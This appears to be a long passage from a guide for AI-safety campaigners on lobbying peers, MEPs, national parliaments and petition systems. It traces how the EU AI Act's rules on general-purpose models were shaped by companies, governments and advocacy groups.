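A 2026 Act removed the remaining hereditary peers when the session ended that spring. Three of the 12 people who spoke before the minister in the January debate were hereditary peers: Fairfax, Lord Colgrain and Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister. Lord Ravensdale, who opened an earlier debate described in UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), was also one. The government agreed to give some hereditary peers life peerages, which allow them to stay.

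Most of the members active on AI were never at risk from the removal of hereditary peers. Hunt, Holmes, Kidron, Clement-Jones, Goldsmith, Berger and Harding are all life peers, and the 17 speakers in the June debate were 16 life peers and a bishop. Labour's promise to make peers retire at the end of the parliament in which they turn 80 would remove others, including Lord Rees and Lord Patel, who both spoke on AI in 2026.

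Before he became prime minister, Burnham called for an elected senate of the nations and regions to replace the Lords. Its members would answer to voters, as US senators do, so volunteers would find it easier to ask for a meeting. Elected members would probably also have to follow their parties more closely than peers do.

### Writing to a peer

Anyone can write to any peer, but peers have no duty to reply, so volunteers lose the advantage over professional campaigners that they have as local voters when they write to their own MP. Volunteers without relevant expertise are therefore usually better off writing to their MP first.

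Peers have no constituents, but a letter writer's professional knowledge can make up for this. Parliament's page on the 2023 debate introduces the speakers by their work, among them an engineer and a former science journalist, and a letter from someone in the same field can tell such a peer something new. Peers use what people send them. In the January debate, Baroness Browning and Clement-Jones drew on a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, and Clement-Jones quoted its finding that 46% of senior managers did not understand AI. Volunteers who belong to a professional body can ask it to send a briefing.

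The usual advice is to write to one peer at a time. Most peers have no staff to sort identical letters, and someone who writes to fifty peers cannot explain why they chose each one. Parliament publishes the list of speakers before many debates, so a volunteer can pick a peer who is already preparing a speech. Someone who works in cyber security, for example, could write to a peer who has spoken on the cyber bill, describe a near miss that their employer would not have to report under current rules, and suggest a question to put to the minister.

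## Why voters have weak ties to Members of the European Parliament

MEPs, unlike members of the House of Lords, face election every five years. But most of them represent a whole country alongside all its other MEPs, and in six member states voters cannot choose between a party's candidates. A voter who writes to an MEP about superintelligence therefore has less electoral influence than one who writes to a member of Congress.

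### How MEPs win their seats

EU law requires proportional representation, so each party wins seats roughly in line with its share of the vote. Member states choose the details, and most use party lists. With a closed list, voters pick a party and the party ranks its candidates. If it wins ten seats, its first ten candidates become MEPs. Other countries also let voters mark preferred candidates, which can change the order. Ireland and Malta use the single transferable vote, in which voters rank individual candidates.

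| Ballot | Member states | MEPs | Share of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Germany, France, Spain, Romania, Hungary, Portugal | 313 | 43% |
| List with preference votes | The other 19 | 387 | 54% |
| Single transferable vote | Ireland, Malta | 20 | 3% |

The European Parliament identifies the closed-list countries, and *2024 European elections* (Sabbati and Grosek, 2023) gives the seat numbers. Preference votes matter less in countries where a candidate needs a great many of them to move up the list, because the party's own order usually stands.

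Belgium, Ireland, Italy and Poland are divided into regional constituencies. Each of the other 23 member states is a single constituency, so 555 of the 720 MEPs represent an entire country. A voter in Munich is a constituent of all 96 German MEPs, while a voter in Manchester has one MP.

### What 5,000 new supporters are worth

In 2024 Germany's Social Democrats won 14 seats with about 5.5 million votes, or nearly 400,000 votes per seat. Party delegates had already settled the order of the list. Suppose the MEP in tenth place spends five years answering letters and wins over 5,000 people who used to vote for other parties, little more than 1% of the votes for an average seat. Even if those votes earned the party an extra seat, it would go to the candidate in fifteenth place. The MEP in tenth place would gain more by impressing the delegates who draw up the next list.

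Ireland elects its 14 MEPs in three constituencies with four or five seats each. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes is elected:

*Quota = valid votes / (seats + 1) + 1, ignoring any fraction*

In an Irish constituency with five seats and 600,000 valid votes, the quota is 100,001. Votes above the quota, and votes for eliminated candidates, pass to each voter's next choice. An MEP who wins over 5,000 people gains about 5% of a quota, which can easily decide the last seat. The MEP may also need those votes to compete with a candidate from the same party. In 2024 Fine Gael ran both Nina Carberry and Maria Walsh in Midlands–North-West, and they had to compete for first preferences, though both were elected.

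### Carey and Shugart on personal reputations

Two American political scientists turned this contrast into a general argument. Carey and Shugart (1995), in *Incentives to Cultivate a Personal Vote*, asked when politicians gain from being well known and liked themselves, rather than from their party's good name. They scored three rules from 0 to 2, with higher scores where a personal reputation is worth more:

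- **Ballot:** party leaders fix the list (0), voters can change the order of the party's candidates (1), or leaders control neither the nominations nor the order (2).
- **Pooling:** a vote for one candidate helps the whole party (0), helps some other candidates (1), or helps nobody else (2).
- **Votes:** people cast one vote for a party (0), support several candidates (1), or cast one vote for a single candidate or faction (2).

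Only 13 of the 27 combinations make practical sense, and the article ranks them from the least personal to the most.

| Politician | Ballot | Pooling | Votes | Rank out of 13 | Seats in the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German MEP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 96 |
| British MP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Irish MEP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| US House member | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

German MEPs and British MPs have similar incentives to build a personal reputation, because party leaders decide who stands for both, but the incentives differ once district size is considered. On a closed list, a personal reputation is worth less as the number of seats grows, since each candidate becomes one name among dozens. An MP is at least the party's only candidate on the local ballot. Where voters can choose between candidates of the same party, a personal reputation is worth more as seats are added, because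 the party usually runs more candidates and each has to work harder to stand out.

Candidates can stand out without helping constituents. Carey and Shugart point out that film stars and athletes can win personal votes in large districts. A Finnish MEP, who competes for preference votes across the whole country, might gain more from a television appearance than from a hundred careful replies about AI. Carey and Shugart's ranking also rests on reasoning alone, because they left testing it to later researchers.

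### How much attention MEPs give voters

The European Parliament is a good place to test how electoral rules affect ties between members and voters, because its members do the same job but are elected under different rules. Surveys by Farrell and others found that MEPs who need personal votes had more contact with constituents and were more likely to keep a permanent local office. In *Representing Europe's Citizens?*, Farrell and Awan-Scully (2007) argued that the Parliament had in crucial respects failed to represent Europeans, despite considerable efforts to raise its status.

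Staff records show a similar pattern. In *How do local staff contribute to the representation of citizens in the EU*, Hermansen and Pegan (2023) studied 1,174 MEPs between 2012 and 2017 and found that they hired more local staff before European and national elections. After allowing for wages, a typical MEP had about two local staff where both kinds of election centred on parties, and almost five where both centred on candidates.

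Electoral rules are only part of the explanation. *Working at Home* reports that about a quarter of MEPs had no local staff in 2023. MEPs from Eurosceptic parties and former local politicians devoted a larger share of their staff to local work than other MEPs from the same country. The MEPs who are easiest for a voter to meet may therefore have little interest in improving EU law.

The best evidence on replies comes from an experiment in *You Have Got Mail!* (De Vries, Dinas and Solaz, 2016). On 29 November 2013, volunteers from all 28 member states emailed all 766 MEPs. Each volunteer wrote to an MEP from their own country, said they were deciding how to vote, and asked what the MEP was doing about inequality or public debt. About 28% of MEPs had sent a proper reply by 10 January, and assistants wrote a third of the replies. About half of legislators answered in similar American studies,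 and 46% of MPs gave a substantive answer to policy questions in a British experiment described by PoliticsHome. The three figures come from different years and questions, but MEPs clearly replied much less often.

Reply rates varied widely by country. About three-quarters of MEPs from Luxembourg and Slovenia replied, but fewer than a quarter of those from France did. Luxembourg and Slovenia had only a few MEPs each, so chance may account for some of the gap.

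It is less clear that preference votes caused MEPs to reply. In an early account of the experiment for Good Authority (2014), De Vries wrote that MEPs seeking re-election were significantly more likely to answer in countries with preference votes. The later paper controlled for other differences between MEPs and still found a gap of about 11 percentage points, but it was no longer statistically significant. The paper may have understated the effect by counting Italy, where voters can cast preference votes, as a closed-list country.

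The subject a voter raised made little difference to whether MEPs replied. De Vries and colleagues took this as a sign that MEPs reply mainly out of duty. That is mildly encouraging for anyone writing about AI, although the experiment did not test a subject as unfamiliar as human extinction.

### Parties, political groups and committees

Hermansen writes in *Constituency service* that MEPs owe their seats to voters and national parties but get their influence from their political groups. The national party decides who gets a winnable place on the list. The group, which brings together like-minded parties from many countries, helps decide who sits on each committee and who leads work on a law. Members of each main group usually vote together, but Simon Hix's 2002 study of MEPs' votes found that when a national party disagrees with its group, its MEPs tend to side with the party.

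A dispute in April 2026 shows that MEPs themselves worry about political leaders' influence. Talks on the AI Omnibus, a law to amend the EU's AI Act, stalled after 12 hours. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026) blamed the centre-right European People's Party, which it accused of following "orders from Merz and Von der Leyen". Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, leads the Christian Democrats, the largest German party in that group. The accusation comes from a rival and may be unfair, but Merz's party chooses its own candidates for the European Parliament, which gives him a kind of influence over its MEPs that no individual voter has.

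Members of the responsible committee do most of the detailed work on a law. An MEP on the agriculture committee who sympathises with a campaigner may have no part in an AI law until the final vote. Even MEPs on the responsible committee usually have to wait for the Commission to propose a text. Until then they can question the Commission, sign letters or write non-binding reports.

MEPs have even less control over treaties. The Council decides whether the EU opens negotiations. Parliament can urge it to do so, and usually has to approve the finished treaty.

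### PauseAI in the European Parliament

PauseAI, which has groups in more than 14 countries, took its campaign to Brussels on 23 February 2026. According to its page for the event, it held a conference inside the European Parliament and then a demonstration outside, calling on the EU to start negotiating a global treaty to pause frontier AI. About 100 people came to the demonstration.

The conference speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive. Fournes argued that Europe could put pressure on the United States because the Dutch company ASML uses German optics to make the machines needed to produce advanced chips. He also said the AI Act was not designed for the risk from superintelligence.

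PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes strong statements by four MEPs from four countries and three political groups. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech conservative, thanked Fournes for "sharing the worries I have". Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, said political momentum was building towards a moratorium. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, called loss of control a real threat. Victor Negrescu, a Romanian vice-president of the Parliament, wanted a global approach. PauseAI reports no question to the Commission, letter or amendment that followed, and agreeing that there is a risk does not commit an MEP to supporting a pause.

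Seven weeks later, Parliament's constitutional affairs committee met members of national parliaments to discuss a possible international convention on AI, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026). This is closer to what PauseAI wants than anything listed in its own account. But the committee already had a draft report to present, and such reports take months, so the conference probably did not prompt it. The meeting also covered AI's effect on elections and cooperation between parliaments.

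Volunteers who want to write to their MEP get less help than British or American volunteers do. ControlAI's *Write to your representative* gives everyone else a template to copy and send to a "local representative", a description that fits few MEPs. In Germany, voters can use Abgeordnetenwatch, a website where anyone can publicly question an MEP or a member of the German parliament. *Make your voice heard on AI Safety* (Witte) explains how to use it for questions about AI, which can be up to 200 characters long with another 1,000 for context. Everyone can see whether the politician has answered, which gives politicians some reason to reply. *What makes MEPs respond?* (Moravecz, 2026) sets out a related experiment in which MEPs receive requests from either a journalist who may quote them or a researcher who will keep them anonymous.

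### ControlAI's work in Germany

ControlAI aims its German campaign at the Bundestag, the national parliament, rather than at MEPs. The group appears in the register of organisations that lobby the Bundestag and the federal government. Its entry of 19 January, the Bundestag's *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026), gives its aim as safety standards and oversight for advanced AI. Its public campaign goes further and calls for a ban on superintelligence.

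By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Germany and Canada combined, about twice as many as two months earlier, with one employee in each country. It did not give a separate figure for Germany. In April, its German statement listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag. The British statement had well over 100 supporters by then, but that campaign was more than a year older. The German page also looked unfinished, with text that called for "Canada" to negotiate an international ban and invited members of the House of Lords to sign.

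The Bundestag is a reasonable place to start even for someone who mainly cares about EU law. Its members can question the German ministers who vote in the Council, and many Bundestag members represent a local district. In March, ControlAI planned to expand into the remaining G7 countries, including France and Italy, so it may soon be lobbying in three of the EU's largest member states without a campaign aimed at MEPs.

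### Whether MEPs are freer to take up AI

Weak ties to voters could also be an advantage. MPs spend much of their week on casework such as housing, while a German MEP has few local favours to do and might have more time for a danger that threatens everyone equally. Twelve MEPs took an early interest in April 2023, when they asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to call a summit on controlling very powerful AI, according to Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023). Britain hosted such a summit seven months later.

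But all 12 were already working on AI legislation, so their jobs in Parliament explain their interest better than the way they won their seats. The four MEPs whom PauseAI quoted don't support the theory either. Only one of them, Negrescu, comes from a closed-list country, compared with 43% of all MEPs, though four people are far too few to show the opposite.

The comparison with the House of Lords points to a weakness in the argument. Peers keep their seats whatever their party thinks of them, but an MEP elected from a closed list can lose a high position on it by annoying the party. Such an MEP is free to take up AI if the party approves or does not care. If the party opposes regulation, the MEP has no local following to rely on for support.

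Volunteers may benefit more from their own freedom to choose which MEPs they contact. A British voter whose MP is uninterested cannot go to another one, but a German can write to any of the country's 96 MEPs and pick those on the committees that handle AI. If five MEPs each had an independent 28% chance of replying, the chance of at least one reply would be 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. A German who joins a party can also ask the people seeking a place on its next European list what they would do about AI.

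## Where influence lay in the making of the EU AI Act

Choosing an MEP on the right committee helps only while that MEP can still change the text. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, and different people could change it at almost every stage. The clearest example is the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Campaigners on superintelligence worry about these models most, but the first draft had no rules for them.

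| Stage | Who could change the text | Rules on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Commission officials | None |
| Council position, December 2022 | National governments, especially the one chairing | Some duties, with the details postponed |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Two rapporteurs, their shadows and their staff | Duties for all foundation models |
| Trilogues, June to December 2023 | A few negotiators and the largest governments | Disclosure for most models, safety duties for the most powerful |
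| Formal adoption, 2024 | In practice, nobody | Unchanged |

### The Commission's draft

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. Nearly half represented businesses, including Google and IBM, according to Schyns's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023). Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and obtains company documents through freedom-of-information requests. The documents are good evidence of what companies asked for, but the group's claims about what companies achieved are weaker because it mostly infers them from the order of events.

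One of the experts, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wanted "red lines" against some kinds of AI, including systems that people can no longer understand and control. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that nobody took him seriously.

Ordinary people could comment through the Commission's public consultations. In a 2020 consultation on its plans, 406 of the 1,215 responses came from individual citizens. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), by the political scientists Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith, used consultation responses to compare what different organisations wanted. All types of organisation supported some regulation, but businesses preferred lighter rules, especially in countries with strong AI industries. The study did not test whether the Commission acted on the responses.

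The April 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment and policing. A model with many possible uses did not fit this scheme. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, later compared this to putting a square peg into a round hole. Council minutes that Schyns obtained show that the Commission saw no need even to define such systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated".

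### How general-purpose AI entered the text

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, opened a Brussels office in 2021 with two staff. In *AMA*, an online question session in January 2022, Brakel and Uuk said they worked mainly with the EU institutions but had also engaged with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France. They thought work in France, Czechia and Sweden was particularly important because France held the Council presidency at the time and the other two were next. The country holding the presidency, which rotates every six months, writes the compromise drafts.

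The presidency's draft of November 2021 was the first to mention general-purpose AI, mainly to exempt it. In March 2022 FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told a hearing in Parliament that such systems should have to meet the Act's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*. In May the French presidency proposed nearly the same requirements, plus a duty to manage risks. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, carried the headline "France backs major FLI position". FLI had argued for the change since 2021 and had just held a workshop on it for MEPs' assistants, but the newsletter does not show that French officials acted because of FLI.

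Companies objected quickly. Google told the Commission in July that general-purpose systems were not themselves high-risk and that some of the rules "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose systems. Both wanted the duties to fall on businesses that used a model in risky ways. OpenAI argued something similar in a white paper that September, which Perrigo obtained from the Commission (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023). The US government made the same complaint in a paper it sent to the Czech presidency.

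Ten civil society groups replied in an open letter in October. They wanted developers and users to share the duties according to their control and resources, and pointed out that the few developers were all very well resourced (Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022)). Politico reported that most people in Brussels found FLI effective. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the centre-right MEP Axel Voss, called its staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, according to NEWS.am's summary of the article.

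*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) records that the Council adopted its position unanimously in December 2022. FLI had got general-purpose AI into the law, and the Council agreed to apply some of the high-risk rules to it. But the companies had got the hardest questions put off, leaving the Commission to decide in a later act, at least a year and a half away, which rules would apply.

### How the rapporteurs worked

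In December 2021 Parliament appointed two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. By June 2022 MEPs had filed thousands of amendments. Any MEP could file one, but the rapporteurs and the shadow rapporteurs from the other groups decided which ideas went into the compromise texts that the committees voted on.

The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any AI system with no fixed purpose as high-risk. Tudorache's group, Renew, wanted the original developers to comply only with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Schyns thought Renew's reasoning echoed that of the technology companies. But Tegmark had asked for the same three standards in March, so FLI's first request was modest enough for a business-friendly group to adopt.

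By mid-January 2023 MEPs had recorded 1,012 lobby meetings on AI. Industry and trade associations had 56% of them and civil society groups 13%. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18. The record is incomplete because only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to report meetings. Their assistants did not, although one told Schyns that assistants and political advisers "do the drafting". Volunteers therefore have good reason to accept a meeting with the assistant of an MEP who is working on the law.

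OpenAI released ChatGPT just before the Council adopted its position, and Parliament still had time to respond. In March 2023 the rapporteurs proposed to treat systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. MEPs reported 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of the year up to October. Parliament then moved to lighter rules for a new category, foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products can build on. Its position of 14 June would have required their developers to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety and democracy, among other things. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to label the output and summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

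OpenAI had asked officials to drop an amendment that would have made many of its products high-risk, and the June text left it out. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. The lobbying may well have helped, but Voss and other MEPs on the right also thought the high-risk label would cover many harmless activities. The text also gave OpenAI duties as a developer, which the Commission had never proposed.

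### The trilogues and the French, German and Italian revolt

Once Parliament had a position, the companies turned to the Commission and national governments. By autumn 2023, senior Commission officials had reported 97 meetings on AI that year. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations (ten of them with Google), 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

Corporate Europe Observatory requested and obtained from Sweden papers that companies had sent to governments. Meta's ran to 134 pages. It set out the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's texts in three columns, as the negotiators' own document did, and put Meta's preferred wording in the fourth, where the final compromise would go. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft responded to a plan for stricter rules on the most capable models. The press did not report the plan until four days later, so no volunteer could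 have written to an MEP about it in time.

In November France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules on foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, without sanctions at first (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). Developers would publish technical information about their models, and the law would cover only the systems built on them, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

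France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country, of any size, to block the Act. The Council passes most laws by a qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a law by opposing it or abstaining. The three countries together had about 47%.

France had reversed its position in 18 months. During that time, former Meta and Google researchers had founded Mistral AI in Paris, and the French government hoped it would compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, who had called for more regulation as digital minister in 2022, became a Mistral adviser and shareholder, then helped organise a letter from 150 companies against the rules. President Emmanuel Macron had dinner with people from Mistral and another start-up, Dust. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that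 he had told the government something one week and heard it announce a policy based on what he had said the next.

The German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported. The company argued for regulating only the uses of models. As a small European firm, it could make an argument about sovereignty that Google could not. The law firm Taylor Wessing, which was not campaigning on the Act, also said in *AI Act at risk* (2023) that the three governments had acted under pressure from their domestic AI companies.

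Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting over the proposal. *AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) had already answered the economic argument that July, saying that Europe's future in AI would depend on investment in computing power, data and talent rather than on regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* called voluntary codes "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation". In a letter on 28 November, AI experts warned the German government that leaving out foundation models would be a historic failure. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the stricter rules for stronger models in weakened form, and the negotiators reached a deal in December after about 36 hours of talks.

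Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

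Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for the big technology companies because it dropped most of what Parliament had wanted, and Mistral's Arthur Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable". But FLI and its allies did well compared with the Commission's draft, which had contained no duties for general-purpose AI, and with the position of three of the most powerful people in Europe, who had wanted to keep such duties voluntary. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, an academic analysis, describes a significant shift towards acting before harm occurs, though it questions whether the rules are enforceable and democratically legitimate.

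Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed on 21 May. Any change at that stage would have reopened the whole deal. Voters who asked their MEP to vote yes were asking for something most MEPs already supported, and requests for stricter rules came at least three months too late.

### No sign of influence by constituents

Neither Corporate Europe Observatory's investigations nor Perrigo's documents mention any change to the Act that resulted from voters writing to or meeting their MEPs. This is weak evidence that voters had no effect, because the investigators were looking for corporate lobbying, their meeting data had categories for types of organisation but none for constituents, and MEPs do not log letters. But if constituents had influenced the rules on general-purpose AI, the advocates who wanted stricter ones would have had good reason to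 say so.

The public influenced the Act indirectly. Millions of people were using ChatGPT by early 2023, which made it hard for MEPs to leave such systems out of it. FLI, which had three staff in Brussels by late 2022, had prepared for this by explaining the issue to assistants and officials. A volunteer who spoke to a member of the responsible committee in 2022 could have done a little of the same.

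### The code of practice

The Act left the details of how developers should test their models and reduce risks to a code of practice. The AI Office, a new part of the Commission, organised the drafting, which thirteen independent experts led in 2024 and 2025. About a thousand people and organisations took part. Individual experts could apply to join, so a volunteer with technical knowledge could comment on the text without going through an MEP.

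Companies again had better access. Model developers had their own workshops with the lead drafters, while civil society groups had fewer chances to speak, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Meta complained in a confidential paper that the second draft was "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the talks in protest at what it called "the exorbitant weight of industry" (De La Feld, 2025).

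The final code, published in July 2025, nevertheless commits developers of the most powerful models to assessing the risk that humans lose control of them. The Act mentions that risk only briefly, in its introductory recitals. Experts thus put the campaigners' main worry into practical rules a year after MEPs finished their work. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it obeys the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The legal duties behind the code have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

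### The Digital Omnibus

The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. In summer 2025 dozens of start-ups asked the EU to pause enforcement of the Act. Days later, so did signatories from a coalition of European companies, including the founders of Mistral and executives at larger firms such as Mercedes-Benz (BeBeez). On 19 November the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk rules and simplify others. An analysis from Fudan University noted that changing such a recent law was delicate, because Parliament and the Council tend to defend compromises they fought hard for.

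The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl opposed the Omnibus. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares it with the companies' lobbying messages and finds many similarities. Five American technology companies spent more than €35 million lobbying the EU in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, which is also critical of them. But the delay had practical reasons too. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) cites both industry pressure and doubts that the EU could publish its guidance in time. Companies also needed technical standards, which private standards bodies were still writing.

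Parliament gave the Omnibus its final approval on 16 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed those rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Banks, which use AI to decide who gets a loan, welcomed the extra time (Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, who thinks the Act regulates too much, complained that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had only gained time.

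The Omnibus also banned AI "nudification" apps, which create fake naked pictures of real people. The ban followed widespread anger at the sexualised images that Grok had produced a few months earlier, so ordinary voters are more likely to have influenced it than any other part of the Act. But journalists, regulators and victims' groups were also demanding action, and the effect of letters to MEPs would be hard to separate from theirs.

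### Reaching the Council through a national parliament

National governments introduced general-purpose AI into the Act and later came close to removing the binding duties. A voter can reach them through a member of the national parliament, but whether this works depends partly on how much that parliament can control what its ministers do in Brussels.

| Country | What parliament can do | Effect on ministers |
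|---|---|---|
| Denmark | The European Affairs Committee hears the government's negotiating position before important decisions | Ministers cannot proceed if a majority objects |
| Finland | The Grand Committee gives its view on EU proposals while talks continue | Ministers are expected to follow it and explain any departure |
| Germany | The Bundestag can adopt an opinion on an EU proposal | The government must take it into account, but can depart from it for important reasons of foreign or European policy |
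| France | Either chamber can pass a resolution | The government can ignore it |

In autumn 2023, a Danish voter could have asked a member of the European Affairs Committee to question the minister about foundation models before the next meeting in Brussels. Denmark has only about 1% of the EU's population, but the big three needed just one more government to block the Act. A German voter could have asked a Bundestag member to seek a formal opinion in favour of binding rules, but the governing parties had a majority, so their MPs would have had to contradict their own ministers. A French voter would have had to counter the influence of the president's dinner guests with a non-binding resolution.

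This route is harder because Council diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, and much of the negotiation happens in closed working groups. Schyns cites an earlier finding by her organisation that business lobbies outnumbered trade unions and NGOs in the Council by 13 to one. Voters in countries with strong freedom-of-information laws can still request the papers. Sweden released Meta's 134 pages, and a voter who had read them could have asked a Swedish MP which of Meta's suggestions the government supported.

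Lobbying a national government works best before it has settled its position, and often works best in the country that holds the Council presidency. Ireland holds the presidency until the end of 2026, and Lithuania takes over in January 2027.

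## Petitions and the European Citizens' Initiative

A meeting or a letter achieves little if the legislator doesn't want to help. But once an official petition has enough signatures, the government or the European Commission is expected to reply, whether or not any legislator takes an interest. The number of signatures needed varies enormously.

| System | Signatures needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|
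| UK Parliament | 10,000 | Written reply from the government |
| UK Parliament | 100,000 | A committee of MPs considers a debate |
| Canadian House of Commons | 500 online or 25 on paper, and an MP to present them | Government reply within 45 days |
| Australian House of Representatives | 1 | A committee can ask the minister to reply, normally within 90 days |
| European Parliament | 1 | A committee examines admissible petitions |
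| European Citizens' Initiative | 1 million, with minimum numbers in seven countries | Commission reply within six months |
| US Congress | No threshold | No duty to reply |

### How British e-petitions work

Any British citizen or UK resident can start a petition on Parliament's website. Five other people must support it before staff check it against the rules. Many petitions never reach that check, as staff explained in UK Parliament's *E Petitions are supposed to be a way to raise alarm*. Once published, a petition stays open for six months.

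Even a very popular petition takes months. On 3 February 2026, someone started a petition to ban animal abusers for life from keeping animals. According to UK Parliament data, it had the five supporters it needed within an hour, but staff did not publish it until 12 March. It passed 10,000 signatures on 2 April and 100,000 the next day. The government replied on 19 May, and the Petitions Committee scheduled a debate on 9 June.

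Nearly every UK Parliament petition that reaches 100,000 signatures gets a debate, usually in Westminster Hall. By April 2026, Parliament listed 52 petitions that MPs had debated, 16 waiting for a debate and only one that MPs would not debate. The government had replied to 282.

Most petitions fall far short of the signature thresholds. The Petitions Committee's list of closed petitions shows that 156 closed between 30 April and 27 May 2025. Of these, 35 (22%) had reached 10,000 signatures and 10 (6%) had reached 100,000. They were among the first petitions of the new Parliament, many on popular subjects such as pensions and fireworks, so they may have done better than usual. repetition.me's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* lists 47 closed petitions assigned to the department in charge of AI policy. Their median was 85 signatures, and only four reached 10,000, though three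 of those passed 100,000.

Debating a petition often changes nothing. More than three million people signed a petition for a general election, and MPs debated it, but no election followed. A petition to repeal the Online Safety Act gathered 550,135 signatures, and the Act remained law after MPs debated the petition in December 2025. The petition against digital identity cards, which nearly three million people signed, is a more encouraging case. MPs debated it the same month, and a few weeks later ministers dropped their plan to make digital ID compulsory for workers. The petition was only part of the pressure, since polls had also turned against the plan and some Labour MPs disliked it.

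### British petitions about AI

None of the British petitions asking for a halt to advanced AI or tighter control of it has reached even 300 signatures, so the government has not had to reply to any of them.

| Request | Period open | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| A global moratorium on AI because of extinction risk | Six months from 2023 | 145 |
| A citizens' assembly on AI, with binding recommendations | March to September 2025 | 85 |
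| A ban on AI until there is an international framework | May to November 2025 | 243 |
| Legal status for the AI Security Institute | May to November 2025 | 39 |
| A ban on all use of AI in the UK | From February 2026 | 249 by 3 June |
| A global ban on superintelligence | March to September 2026 | 63 in the summer |

The 2023 UK Parliament petition *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology* asked for a pause until safety research "catches up". *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* (Woolley, 2026) asked the government to seek a global agreement and encourage a safe path for developing advanced AI. It was still open when OpenAI disclosed the July hack and when Alex Sobel introduced his bill in September.

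These numbers are a poor measure of public opinion. Thousands of people have emailed their MPs through ControlAI's website, which takes about as long as signing a petition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement against superintelligence that gathered more than 100,000 signatures from around the world. The most likely reason Woolley's petition got only 63 signatures is that no large organisation sent its supporters to it.

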